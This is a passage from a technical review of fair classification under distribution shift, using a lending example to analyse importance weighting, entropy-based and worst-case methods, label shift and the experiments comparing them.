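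The penalty also treats each prediction as a randomised decision, so an applicant with a prediction of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of an acceptance. Suppose every repayer in group A has a prediction of 0.6, while half of group B's repayers have 0.8 and the other half have 0.4. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.6 by this measure. But a lender that accepts everyone above 0.5 would accept all of group A's repayers and only half of group B's.

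### The inverted density ratio

Neither version of the method weights the labels, but both need the ratio p/q for every applicant. Because this ratio is the inverse of the importance weight w, estimation errors matter in different places. If the lender estimates 1/w for fishermen as 0.02 instead of 0.01, the importance weight would be half the correct value, but the robust prediction in the earlier example moves only from 50.3% to about 50.6%. Errors matter more where source applicants are common and target applicants are rare. There, the log odds are multiplied by a large 1/w, which affects many of the old records the lender uses to fit θ.

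Liu and Ziebart treat estimating the ratio as a separate problem. Rezaei and colleagues estimate it using kernel density estimation on the first two principal components, the two directions in which the covariates vary most, and report that on one dataset the results were highly sensitive to the estimates. A shift that does not appear in those two directions does not affect the estimated ratio. Rezaei and colleagues also add a small constant to every estimated density to avoid extreme ratios. Where both densities are well below that constant, the ratio is about the same for everyone, and the predictions no longer move towards 50% as they should in theory.

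### Rewarding confident predictions

*Fairness under Covariate Shift* starts from the ordinary loss on the source and adds a term that it calculates from unlabelled target points. Let z(x) = p(x)/q(x) be the same inverted ratio as before, C(x) the expected log loss at x, and H(x) the entropy of the prediction there. With L_S and L_T for the average loss in the source and target, and E_T for a target average, the claim is:

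L_T ≤ L_S + ε × E_T[exp(−z) H]

The number ε is the largest factor by which the true probability of any label exceeds the predicted one, for any target applicant. It is at least 1, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The proof takes two lines:

L_T − L_S = E_T[(1 − z) C] ≤ E_T[exp(−z) C]

C = −Σ P(y | x) log P̂(y | x) ≤ −ε Σ P̂(y | x) log P̂(y | x) = εH

The first line uses the fact that 1 − z is never more than exp(−z), and the second replaces each true probability with ε times the predicted one, P̂. The argument holds in this order, but the published proof applies the steps in the opposite order, which fails where z is above 1 because multiplying by the negative number 1 − z reverses the inequality.

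The classifier does not use the group attribute a, so the bound concerns x alone and requires P(y | x) to be the same in both populations. Covariate shift keeps P(y | x, a) fixed, but P(y | x) can change if the mix of groups at a given x changes. The same proof works if z is instead the ratio for x and a together.

The factor exp(−z) is 0.99 for fishermen and 0.33 for everyone else, so training rewards confident predictions most for the applicants whom the old records cover worst. Liu and Ziebart's game instead uses the same ratio to make predictions least confident for those applicants.

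Whether predictions should be confident depends on how the labels are arranged. If repayers and defaulters form separate clusters with few people in between, confident predictions keep the decision boundary out of the clusters, and labels from one part of a cluster can inform predictions in the rest. But if people with the same covariates differ in whether they repay, confident predictions are a mistake. The table shows three possible predictions for applicants who repay with probability 0.8.

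| Predicted probability | Entropy | ε | ε × entropy | True log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 20 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 80 | 4.48 | 3.69 |

Raising the prediction from 0.80 to 0.99 reduces the entropy by almost 90% but nearly doubles the loss, and a prediction of 0.01 has the same low entropy as 0.99. The bound holds in each row because ε increases. But ε is fixed during training, so the classifier can reduce the objective while its target loss gets worse. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* that minimising entropy on unlabelled test data can amplify spurious correlations and cause overconfident errors.

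To keep ε small, the method first trains on the source loss alone for several epochs. The researchers checked ε by training one classifier on source labels and another on target labels, then comparing their predicted probabilities. At most four points in each comparison had a ratio above 5. A lender without target labels could not repeat this check. The comparison also used a validation set split from the source data, whereas the theorem requires the limit to hold across the target. The comparison did not cover the classifier produced by minimising the entropy.

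### The cost when nothing has shifted

If the source and target are identical, z is 1 everywhere and L_T equals L_S, but the extra term is still 0.37 × ε × the average entropy. The term therefore affects what the classifier learns. With ε set to 1, the objective for applicants who repay with probability 0.8 is lowest at a prediction of 0.88.

The average of exp(−z) over the target is always at least 0.37. In the fishermen example it is 0.40, so the overall pressure towards confidence is hardly greater than it would be without a shift. The same two-line proof works if exp(−z) is replaced with max(0, 1 − z). That version would be tighter and would vanish without a shift. In the example, it would put a factor of 0.99 on fishermen and zero on everyone else.

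The method does not estimate the two densities. It trains a second network, v, to stand for z, under two constraints:

(1/m) Σ v(x′ⱼ) = 1 and (1/n) Σ 1/v(xᵢ) = 1

The first average is over m target points and the second over n source points. The true ratio satisfies both constraints in large samples, but so does v = 1 everywhere, so the constraints do not determine the ratio. Training alternates between choosing v to maximise the weighted entropy and choosing the classifier to minimise the whole objective. If v can represent the true ratio, the maximum is at least as large as the true term, so the bound still holds. But the maximising v tends to be low wherever the classifier is uncertain, whether or not source data are scarce there. The researchers report that v was mostly below 1 on target points and mostly above 1 on source points. That is the right direction, although the classifier's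 uncertainty about the target points could produce the same pattern.

### Comparing the two sample bounds

The main theoretical argument for the weighted entropy is that large importance weights do not make it noisy. For K candidate classifiers, and losses between 0 and 1, *Fairness under Covariate Shift* proves that with probability at least 1 − 2δ the population value of the objective exceeds its sample value by at most:

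2√(2 log K / n) + 2ε√(2 log K / m) + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n) + 3ε√(log(2/δ) / 2m)

Unlike the corresponding bound for importance weighting, this bound does not include the largest weight or the second moment, because exp(−z) never exceeds 1. The table compares the two margins for 1,000 source records, ten candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, assuming the lender knows the ratios.

| Shift | Importance weighting | Weighted entropy, 1,000 target points | Weighted entropy, 50 target points |
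|---|---|---|---|
| Group B in the worked example (largest weight 1.4) | 0.12 | 0.53 | 1.45 |
| Fishermen 1 in 1,000 (largest weight 100) | 0.69 | 0.53 | 1.45 |
| Fishermen 1 in 10,000 (largest weight 1,000) | 4.6 | 0.53 | 1.45 |

The weighted entropy has the smaller margin in both fishermen examples with 1,000 target points, but only in the more extreme one with 50, the number used in the main experiments. Even in that example, the margin with 50 points is above 1 when ε is at its lowest possible value, so the bound guarantees nothing.

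The margin for importance weighting is around the target loss itself and shrinks as the lender collects old records, whereas the margin for the weighted entropy is around an upper limit on that loss. More data lets the lender estimate the limit more precisely but does not remove the gap between the limit and the true loss. Using the weighted entropy therefore reduces variance but introduces a bias whose size depends on ε, which the lender does not know.

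### Matching the groups' representations

The network's early layers turn an applicant's covariates into a list of learned features, R(x), and the later layers classify applicants from those features alone. For fairness, a penalty pushes the features of group A's and group B's target applicants towards the same distribution. The penalty uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the square root of the smallest average squared distance needed to move one set of points onto the other.

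This requires only x and a, so the lender can calculate it for the new applicants. *Preserving Fairness in AI Under Domain Shift* describes a related approach that uses unlabelled new data to update a fair model so that its internal representation stays unbiased.

If the distributions match exactly, any classifier that sees only R(x) accepts the same proportion of both groups. That is demographic parity, but the method's stated aim is equalized odds. To see how the two are related, suppose that both groups have true positive rate T and false positive rate F, and that a proportion r_A of group A and r_B of group B would repay. Each group's acceptance rate is T × r + F × (1 − r), so:

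acceptance rate in A − acceptance rate in B = (r_A − r_B) × (T − F)

Equalized odds and demographic parity can therefore both hold only if the groups repay equally often, or if T = F, in which case the decisions carry no information about repayment. In the new region, 50% of group A and 38% of group B would repay. A classifier with T = 0.8 and F = 0.2 in both groups therefore accepts 7 percentage points more of group A than of group B. Equal opportunity alone does not conflict with parity in this way, because it allows the false positive rates to differ.

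Matching can still help up to a point. Suppose the lender accepts everyone with a steady income, and raises group B's acceptance rate by also accepting some of group B's other applicants at random.

| Group B's acceptance rate | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 (parity with group A) | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

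Moving part of the way towards parity halves the sum of the gaps, but moving all the way undoes much of that gain. The lender can't tell where to stop from the distance between the groups' features. It would need an estimate of who repays, which again requires the outcome model.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) explains that matching the groups' features separately among repayers and among defaulters would give equalized odds directly. On target data, however, this requires the missing labels. The same work also lists methods that align the features both within each label and overall. By the reasoning above, if the groups repaid at different rates and a method achieved both alignments exactly, the features would contain no information about repayment.

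Matching has another problem when only group B's covariates shift. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* points out that the network then places group B's new applicants in the same region as group A's, while group B's old records may lie elsewhere. Most labelled examples in the shared region come from group A, so the classifier applies group A's pattern of repayment to group B. The researchers offer the weighted entropy as the remedy, but low entropy makes the predictions for group B confident without supplying the labels that would make them correct.

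A classifier that confidently gives everyone the same answer has zero entropy and no gaps in true or false positive rates. If its features are also the same for everyone, the distance between the groups is zero too. Only the loss on the source labels discourages this outcome, so a small gap from this kind of training means little unless the accuracy is also reported.

### Pseudo-labels

Self-training replaces the missing labels with a model's own confident predictions, called pseudo-labels. In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to give the same answer for an input and for altered versions of it, such as a cropped photograph, using its earlier predictions as labels. They give this consistency loss more weight for combinations of group and label with few confident pseudo-labels. They prove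 a limit on the equalized odds gap that holds if the starting classifier is reasonably accurate and fair in both populations, and if the alterations connect the members of each combination well enough for labels to spread through it. They tested the method by transferring a gender classifier from one collection of face photographs to another, with race as the group attribute. Fair training on the source alone gave 74.4% accuracy in the target and an average gap of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary self-training raised accuracy to 83.9% but left the gap at 9.3, while their method reached 85.5% and 5.7. Its accuracy was only 77.3% when the alterations were limited to cropping and flipping, so it depends on alterations that change the input a lot without changing the label. These are easy to find for photographs, but a lender can't be sure that changing an applicant's income or debt leaves repayment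 unchanged.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods use unlabelled target data, but none solves the lender's whole problem. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) also uses pseudo-labels on faces, to reduce the difference in accuracy between men and women. Gender is both the label and the group in that paper, so the criterion is not equal opportunity between groups that share a separate outcome. In *Learning Fair Domain Adaptation with Virtual Label Distribution* (2026), fairness means similar performance across label categories. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) uses the same kind of data as the lender has, labelled in the source and unlabelled in the target, and requires less than full equality of the conditional distributions. However, it includes no fairness constraint and still uses the density ratio.

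Asiaee and Aryan address group fairness with unlabelled target data. Their method estimates each group's new rate of positive labels, uses it to correct the predicted probabilities, and sets a separate threshold for each group to achieve demographic parity. However, it assumes label shift within groups. In the worked example, the share of group B with a steady income fell from 50% to 30% in the unlabelled applications. Under label shift, this would mean that only 17% of group B would repay, whereas under covariate shift the figure is 38%. The correction would also lower the predicted repayment probability for group B applicants with a steady income from 0.80 to 0.44, although under covariate shift the true probability is still 0.80.

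## What have experiments with fair classifiers under covariate shift found?

The two most direct comparisons of these methods produced conflicting results. Rezaei and colleagues found that their method, which assumes the worst about the missing labels, usually had the smallest equal opportunity gap. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* reported that the same method did consistently badly and that the paper's own method, which rewards confident predictions, did best. Both studies included importance weighting as a baseline, and it did not perform best in either.

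### The two designs

Both teams created the shift themselves in public datasets. They standardised the numerical features and found the first principal component, the direction in which the records vary most. Each record's position along it determined its chance of entering the source or the target. The teams did not use the labels to make this split, so covariate shift held by construction.

| | Rezaei and colleagues | *Fairness under Covariate Shift* |
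|---|---|---|
| Datasets (records, features) | COMPAS (6,167, 10), German credit (1,000, 20), Drug (1,885, 11), Arrhythmia (452, 279) | Adult (2,213, 97), Communities and Crime (2,185, 122), Drug, Arrhythmia |
| Type of classifier | Logistic | Four-layer neural network |
| Unlabelled target records for training | 40% of the dataset | 50 |
| Fairness measure | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
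| Runs per setting | 10 | 50 |

The task in the Drug dataset is to classify drug users from their personality and demographics, and the task in Arrhythmia is to detect an irregular heartbeat. Each record in Communities and Crime is a whole community, and the two groups are communities with and without a white majority.

Rezaei and colleagues used three strengths of shift. They sampled the target using a normal curve with the component's own mean and standard deviation σ. The source's curve had a mean higher by α and a standard deviation of σ/β, with (α, β) set to (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1.5, 3). For normal curves like these, the importance weights have a finite second moment only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In the last two settings it was only a half and a third of the target's, so the second moment would have been infinite if the samples had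 followed the curves exactly. They didn't, because each sample took 40% of a finite dataset without replacement.

In the second study, a record's chance of entering the target was proportional to:

exp(γ × (position − b))

Here b is the point with 40% of the records above it, and γ was 10 in the main experiments. At each draw, a record half a unit above b was about 148 times as likely to enter the target as one at b, and a record half a unit below b was about 1/148 as likely. Since the target had to contain 40% of the records, it must have consisted almost entirely of those above b, while the source received the rest. The source and target hardly overlapped, so the support condition nearly failed. In the lender example, this would mean that nearly all the new applicants were seasonal fishermen and the old region had almost none. Weights can't correct for so little overlap, so this experiment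 mostly tests how well each method extrapolates.

### How the worst-case method did in its authors' tests

Rezaei and colleagues compared their method with six others. Three had no fairness constraint: ordinary logistic regression, importance-weighted logistic regression, and Liu and Ziebart's robust version. The other three were a fair logistic regression trained on source data, the same model with importance weights, and Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method, which adjusts a trained classifier's decisions.

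In their preprint, the new method had the lowest average equal opportunity gap in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and shift. In four of those, it also matched or beat the best baseline on prediction error. The details vary by dataset:

- On German credit it had the lowest gap at every strength of shift. The gaps of the other methods grew with the shift, except for Liu and Ziebart's.
- On Drug its gap was high at first, but it became the lowest as the shift grew, with an error as low as that of the best baselines.
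- On Arrhythmia it had the lowest gap but a slightly higher error than other methods.
- On COMPAS it had the lowest gap throughout. At the larger shifts, however, the best weight on the fairness penalty was close to zero, so the method was nearly the same as Liu and Ziebart's. Rezaei and colleagues concluded that this particular shift happened to favour fairness.

The weighted fair logistic regression is the most relevant baseline here because it is the only one in either study that combines importance weights with a fairness constraint on the labels. It had the lowest gap in at most two of the 12 settings (ignoring ties), and on German credit its gap grew with the shift. Rezaei and colleagues present the results as plots and do not discuss this baseline separately, so readers cannot tell from the text whether weighting made the fair logistic regression better or worse.

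The twelve settings also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only four datasets. Each run used 80% of a dataset, so the ten repeats reused many of the same people. The Arrhythmia target contained only about 180 people. If half of them had the positive label and the groups were equal in size, each group's true positive rate would be estimated from about 45 people. With true positive rates near 0.7, the standard error of the gap between groups in a single run would be about 0.10.

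### Weighted networks in the second study

*Fairness under Covariate Shift* tested two importance-weighted networks, one using weights from KLIEP and the other from LSIF. For the Adult dataset, it reports each method's target error and the difference in accuracy between men and women.

| Method | Error (%) | Accuracy difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted entropy with matching (the new method) | 14.8 | 3.0 |
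| Ordinary network | 17.7 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| LSIF weights with matching | 19.4 | 6.7 |
| KLIEP weights with matching | 20.8 | 4.4 |
| Fair training for many possible reweightings | 22.5 | 6.1 |
| Worst-case method of Rezaei and colleagues | 33.6 | 11.9 |
| Recalculating the network's normalisation on target data | 63.4 | 11.1 |

Both weighted networks made more errors than the ordinary one, but the weights may not be the cause, since the weighted networks also had the penalty that matches the two groups' features in the target. The researchers also tested their method without its entropy term, which leaves an unweighted network with the matching penalty. Its error on Adult was 23.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points across runs. Both weighted networks had lower error than this, so the weights may even have helped. The comparison isn't exact, because the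 paper doesn't give the strength of the penalty in the weighted networks.

With 50 target records and groups of equal size, there are only about 25 people per group for the penalty to match. When the researchers increased the penalty's strength on Adult from 0.01 to 1, their method's error rose from 14.8% to 42.3%, with a standard deviation of 32.6 points. At 0.01, the strength they chose, the equalized odds gap was 0.075, compared with 0.091 without the penalty. Adding the entropy term reduced the gap more, from 0.131 to 0.075.

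The weights had to be estimated from the same 50 target records. A lender with thousands of applications could estimate them far better. The weights also affected only the prediction loss, because the matching penalty uses no labels. The experiment therefore did not test a weighted equal opportunity constraint, where the variance problem is worst.

### The variance figures on Drug

The clearest evidence of instability comes from the Drug dataset. The researchers report that the weighted networks had up to 20 to 40 times as much variance in error as their own method, and up to 10 to 12 times as much in the equalized odds gap. Their method's error had a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. If "variance" has its technical meaning, the standard deviation for the weighted networks was at most about 0.9 points, which would be unremarkable. If it refers to the standard deviations in the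 plots, theirs was as high as 5.7 points.

The researchers also report that their method's equalized odds gap on Drug was 0.002, about 32.5 times smaller than LSIF's. LSIF's gap was therefore roughly 0.065, which is smaller than the new method's gap on Adult.

On Drug, the gap of 0.002 and the nearly constant error of 32.9% may mean that the classifier gives almost everyone the same label. Such a classifier would have almost no gap, and its error would roughly equal the share of the rarer label in the target. That share changes little between runs because nearly the same records enter the target each time. The share of positive predictions would confirm or rule out this explanation, but the paper's tables give only errors and gaps. If it is correct, the very low variance on Drug is not an advantage, and ratios with that variance as the denominator provide little evidence about importance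 weighting.

Results on the other two datasets were less dramatic. On Arrhythmia, the new method had an error of 29.7%, slightly higher than the ordinary network's, and a gap of 0.077, the smallest by about 30%. On Communities and Crime, the researchers describe its gap as very low, but it is 0.33 in their tables, with an error of about 35%.

### When only one group shifts

For asymmetric shift, the researchers applied the same sampling to one group and split the other at random. When the first group was shifted, the new method had up to about half the equalized odds gap of the baselines at similar error on Adult and Arrhythmia. On Communities and Crime, an ordinary network and adversarial debiasing did about as well as the new method. When the other group was shifted, the two weighted networks had gaps on Drug about ten and five times as large as the new method's.

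When only one group shifted, all the methods made fewer errors than when both did, but equalized odds worsened more. This fits the worked example, in which the fairness gaps arose because only group B changed.

The researchers also compared their method with and without the entropy term, keeping the matching penalty in both versions. The figures are means and standard deviations over 50 runs.

| Dataset | Measure | Without entropy | With entropy |
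|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | Error (%) | 28.6 ± 3.1 | 27.6 ± 3.0 |
| Arrhythmia | Equalized odds gap | 0.080 ± 0.032 | 0.071 ± 0.037 |
| Drug | Error (%) | 35.9 ± 3.4 | 31.9 ± 0.2 |
| Drug | Equalized odds gap | 0.076 ± 0.043 | 0.006 ± 0.013 |

The improvement on Arrhythmia is small compared with the variation between runs. The improvement on Drug is large, but near-constant predictions would again produce this pattern. The version without entropy uses no importance weights, yet its error on Drug has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so at least some of the instability on this dataset does not come from weighting.

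### Why the worst-case method did well in one study and badly in the other

The choice of datasets can't be the whole explanation, because Drug and Arrhythmia appear in both studies. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* attributes the worst-case method's poor results to its need for explicit estimates of the source and target densities, which are very hard to get with many features and few records. Rezaei and colleagues had themselves reported that the method was sensitive to density estimates on Drug at lower shifts, and estimating the densities on two principal components instead of one improved the results significantly.

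The worst-case method also depends on the ratio p/q more than weighting does, because it uses the ratio again for every prediction, whereas importance weights affect a classifier only during training. When source and target hardly overlap, the ratio is close to zero for most of the target, so an applicant's features have little effect on the prediction. The prediction then depends mainly on the terms that enforce fairness and the estimated share of positive labels, which are nearly the same for all members of a group. This could produce an error like the 33.6% on Adult, but nobody has tested the explanation, and the estimated ratios may have been less extreme than the true ones.

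The shortage of target records probably contributed. The worst-case method relies on target records at several steps, and Rezaei and colleagues had about 750 on Drug, compared with 50 in the second study. When the second team varied the number of target records on Adult, the worst-case method's error fell as the number grew, but their own method did better with every number they tried.

The two teams also used different fairness measures. Equalized odds adds a second constraint, which can reduce accuracy, but that alone seems unlikely to explain an error almost twice that of an ordinary network. Poor tuning is another possible explanation, although the second team ran a new grid search for the worst-case method and reported its best results.

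The second team's method needed careful tuning. The best weight on its entropy term was 1 on Adult, 0.1 on Drug, 0.01 on Arrhythmia and 0.005 on Communities and Crime, a 200-fold range. On Adult, a weight of 0.01 gave an error of 20.9%, worse than the ordinary network and LSIF. The team chose these values by grid search but does not say whether it scored the candidates on source labels or on target labels, which a lender would not have. Rezaei and colleagues chose their regularisation strength as if there were no shift.

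The studies differ in too many ways for their results to identify a single cause. A useful next experiment would run both methods on both sets of splits, otherwise varying only the number of target records.

### What constructed shifts leave untested

A shift along the first principal component is unusually easy to find. Rezaei and colleagues estimated densities on the first two components, so their estimates covered the direction of the shift by design. A lender would not have this advantage, because it does not know in advance which combination of features has changed.

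Neither team reports using a more careful form of weighting, either by tuning how strongly to weight or by using an outcome model to calculate the fairness constraint on target covariates. Asiaee and Aryan recommend a baseline with the best available population correction, and by that standard both comparisons had weak baselines.

In each study, the best-performing method was the one the researchers had proposed themselves. The second study also independently tested the first study's method, which performed poorly. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (2023), by a third group, used similar biased sampling with parameters (α, β) to test a method that aims to keep a network fair when its parameters change slightly. The method was consistently fairer than standard training, adversarial training and fairness regularisation when the shift was small, but its advantage shrank as the shift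 grew. The researchers attribute this to an approximation in the method that is accurate only for mild shifts.

### Shifts that researchers did not construct

Rezaei and colleagues called for tests on naturally biased data. The American Community Survey provides such data, because the same questions go to people in every US state each year. Ding and colleagues used it to train and evaluate several fairness interventions. Even when they trained and tested an intervention within a single state, its performance could differ markedly from state to state. As described earlier for demographic parity, the interventions' results were unpredictable when the state changed and much more stable across years.

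On this evidence, a lender moving to a new region faces a harder problem than one that keeps using its classifier in the same place for a few years. The tests used general fairness methods, though, so they do not show whether importance weighting would have reduced the unpredictability.

Chen and colleagues used the same survey to compare theoretical limits on how much fairness can change with the changes that would occur in practice. Their policies had one acceptance threshold per group, set in one state and applied in another. They used limits that assume covariate shift for moves between states, and a limit that assumes label shift for the move from 2014 to 2018. They had to choose which assumption to use in each case because real data are not labelled with the type of shift.

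*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) compares a new method with a support vector machine (a standard classifier) and three existing fairness methods. The researchers trained every method only on California data to predict whether a person has public health insurance, then tested it in eight states. The three existing fairness methods performed very similarly to the support vector machine on both accuracy and fairness in every state. The new method scored best on a ratio-based fairness measure in all eight states, and its scores were the most consistent.

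The new method had the highest F1 score in five states but did poorly in Florida, Georgia and Texas. F1 is an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Far fewer people have public coverage in those three states than in the other five. States set some of their own eligibility rules for public insurance, so people with the same covariates may have different chances of coverage in different states. The poor results may therefore not be due to covariate shift.

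Classifiers trained on photographs show a similar loss of fairness. *How Robust is Your Fairness?* (2022) tested networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with "chubby" as the group attribute. LAFTR, the adversarial method mentioned earlier, had a gap of 31.0% on the original test images, 35.9% after a shift in age and 37.5% after a shift in image quality. The researchers' own method, CUMA, had almost the same gap on the original images, but its gap grew by only about 1.6 points under the shifts.

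### Newer benchmarks

In the newest benchmarks, researchers often assume that the developer has no target data at all. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, criticise earlier benchmarks for artificially splitting one dataset into several populations, which often fails to produce a meaningful shift. Their benchmark contains 100,000 face images in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They paid 66 people to label 15 attributes, including sex, race and age, and at least three people labelled each image.

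In the benchmark's main fairness task, a classifier trains on some styles and must be accurate and fair on one it has never seen. The new images were harder for existing methods than earlier datasets were, although each result is an average of only three runs. Taturyan and colleagues likewise seek guarantees for any mix of groups, so the developer doesn't need to know the target population. This work is useful to developers who can't collect target data, but it doesn't use the target covariates that importance weighting relies on.

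The face benchmark also differs from the lender's problem in the kinds of shift it includes. Lin and colleagues count any change in the input distribution as covariate shift, and they deliberately include styles in which the correlation between group and label changes too. A method may therefore fail on the benchmark because of the new inputs, the new correlations or both.

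## What if the covariate-shift assumption is wrong?

In the two direct comparisons of fair classifiers, the researchers split each dataset without using the labels, so covariate shift held by construction. A lender entering a new region has no such guarantee. It can see that 30% of group B's new applicants have a steady income, down from 50%, but it can't tell what caused the drop.

### Two explanations for the same applications

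Perhaps fewer people in group B have steady work, while people with the same income repay as often as before. That is covariate shift. Or perhaps a local recession has made default more common in group B, while repayers and defaulters have the same mix of incomes as they did in the old region. That is label shift within groups. In the old region, 80% of group B's repayers and 20% of its defaulters had a steady income. If a share π of the new applicants would repay, then:

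0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.3

The solution is π = 1/6. The table compares the two explanations for group B.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a steady income | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share who would repay | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Repayment rate with a steady income | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Repayment rate without one | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| True positive rate | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.20 |
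| Gap in true positive rates with group A | 0.17 | 0 |
| Error rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both columns fit the old records and the new applications perfectly, but the classifier violates equal opportunity under covariate shift and satisfies equalized odds exactly under label shift. Collecting more applications would not show which shift occurred, because it would only confirm the 30% figure. Learning the classifier's overall error rate in group B would not show it either, because that rate is 0.20 in both cases.

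Acting on the wrong explanation can create unfairness. Under covariate shift, the lender could close the gap by also accepting a random 46% of group B applicants without a steady income. If the shift is actually label shift, this policy raises group B's true positive rate to 0.89 and its false positive rate to 0.57, compared with 0.80 and 0.20 for group A. Only about 5% of the extra borrowers would repay, instead of the expected 20%.

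Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result for accuracy in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if we know the source distribution and the target covariate distribution exactly, we can't calculate an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy without an assumption that also determines the target P(y | x), so no single method works for every kind of shift. In their example of two classes with normally distributed features, they state that covariate shift and label shift imply different error rates for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because the rates coincide if the source classes are equally common and the classifier divides them midway between their means, but the conclusion needs only one classifier for which the rates differ.

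Unlabelled data can never contradict covariate shift while the support condition holds, because any mix of applicants is compatible with unchanged repayment rates. They can contradict label shift, which requires group B's share with a steady income to lie between 20% and 80%, so a share of 10% would rule it out. This restriction is much tighter with many features. However, ruling out label shift does not establish covariate shift, because both the covariates and the repayment rates may have changed.

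Fairness may have changed even if the applications look the same in both regions. Suppose half of group B still has a steady income, but the repayment rate among the rest has risen from 0.2 to 0.4. The true positive rate then falls from 0.80 to 0.67. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) makes the same point about accuracy and proposes a compromise called sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features can change together while the distribution of the remaining features, given those labels and features, stays fixed. Sparse joint shift covers both label shift and covariate shift limited to a few features, but it is still an assumption about labels the lender cannot see.

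### Label shift within groups

Fairness research has concentrated on covariate shift. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* tabulates 26 methods, of which 11 address only covariate shift and one addresses only label shift. Asiaee and Aryan worked out what happens to fairness when P(x | y, a) stays fixed and each group's rate of positive labels changes separately.

As the lending example showed earlier, equalized odds carries over unchanged, because each group's repayers and defaulters keep the same features as before. The acceptance rate does change, because it mixes the group's true and false positive rates, TPR and FPR:

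acceptance rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

If a classifier satisfies demographic parity both before and after the shift, subtracting one equality from the other gives:

(change in π_A) × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = (change in π_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

In the lending example, TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both groups, so parity holds only if both repayment rates change by the same amount. Group A's rate does not change, but group B's falls by 0.33, which creates a gap of 0.33 × 0.6 ≈ 0.20. A classifier with TPR = FPR in both groups would keep parity, but it would be uninformative.

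Under this assumption the lender can estimate target fairness and accuracy without target labels:

1. Count each group's true and false positive rates in the old records.
2. Estimate each group's new repayment rate by solving the acceptance formula for π. For group B, this gives (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 1/6. An alternative starts from a guess at π, corrects every applicant's predicted probability for it, takes the average as the next guess and repeats.
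3. Calculate each group's error rate as π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR, and average over the groups in their new proportions.
4. If the lender wants demographic parity, find the thresholds that give both groups the same acceptance rate. Repeat for a range of acceptance rates and keep the one with the lowest estimated error.

None of these steps weights individual records, so in the earlier example with 2,000 records, the standard error of the gap in true positive rates stays at 0.070 however large the shift is. Under covariate shift it was 0.115 or 0.52, depending on the weights. This gives the lender a strong incentive to assume label shift, but a smaller standard error is not evidence that the assumption holds.

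Asiaee and Aryan tested the theory on simulated data with two normally distributed features. As they varied the groups' rates of positive labels, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03, while the demographic parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. In one setting, the groups swapped their rates of 0.3 and 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
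| No adjustment | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 |
| New thresholds only | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 |
| Corrected probabilities and new thresholds | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 |

Nearly all the improvement in parity came from the thresholds, which also made equalized odds worse. On the Adult census data, the full method reduced the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 under a moderate shift, while accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.821. The researchers created that shift by resampling people within each combination of group and label, which guarantees label shift, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but can't measure how often real shifts take this form.

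### Unrecorded covariates

Covariate shift can also fail because the lender did not record something that affects repayment. Suppose savings do, but the application form doesn't ask about them. Among group B applicants without a steady income, those with savings repay with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.1. In the old region, 25% of them have savings, which gives the overall repayment rate of 0.2.

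| Share with savings in the new region | Repayment rate without a steady income | True positive rate | Gap with group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Because the form asks only about income, covariate shift holds only in the middle row, but the lender would estimate a gap of 0.17 in all three rows. If the form had also asked about savings, covariate shift would hold in every row.

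The lender can make covariate shift more plausible by recording more covariates. However, Maia Polo and Vicente proved that adding a covariate never lowers the second moment of the weights, so the weighted estimates will be at least as noisy, and often much noisier.

Adding covariates can also make the assumption less plausible. Singh and colleagues give the example of predicting flu from age group, exposure risk and body temperature. Clinicians take the temperature at some sites and patients take their own at others, so the same reading is stronger evidence of flu at one site than at another. P(flu | age, exposure, temperature) then differs across sites, even if P(flu | age, exposure) is stable.

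### Choosing features with a causal graph

Singh and colleagues propose leaving out features like temperature. The developer draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and adds a node for the population. An arrow from that node to a variable means that the variable's relationship to its causes may change. The method then looks for a set of features S that meets two conditions:

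- P(y | S) is the same in both populations.
- P(S | y, a) is the same in both populations, if the aim is equalized odds. For demographic parity, P(S | a) must be the same instead.

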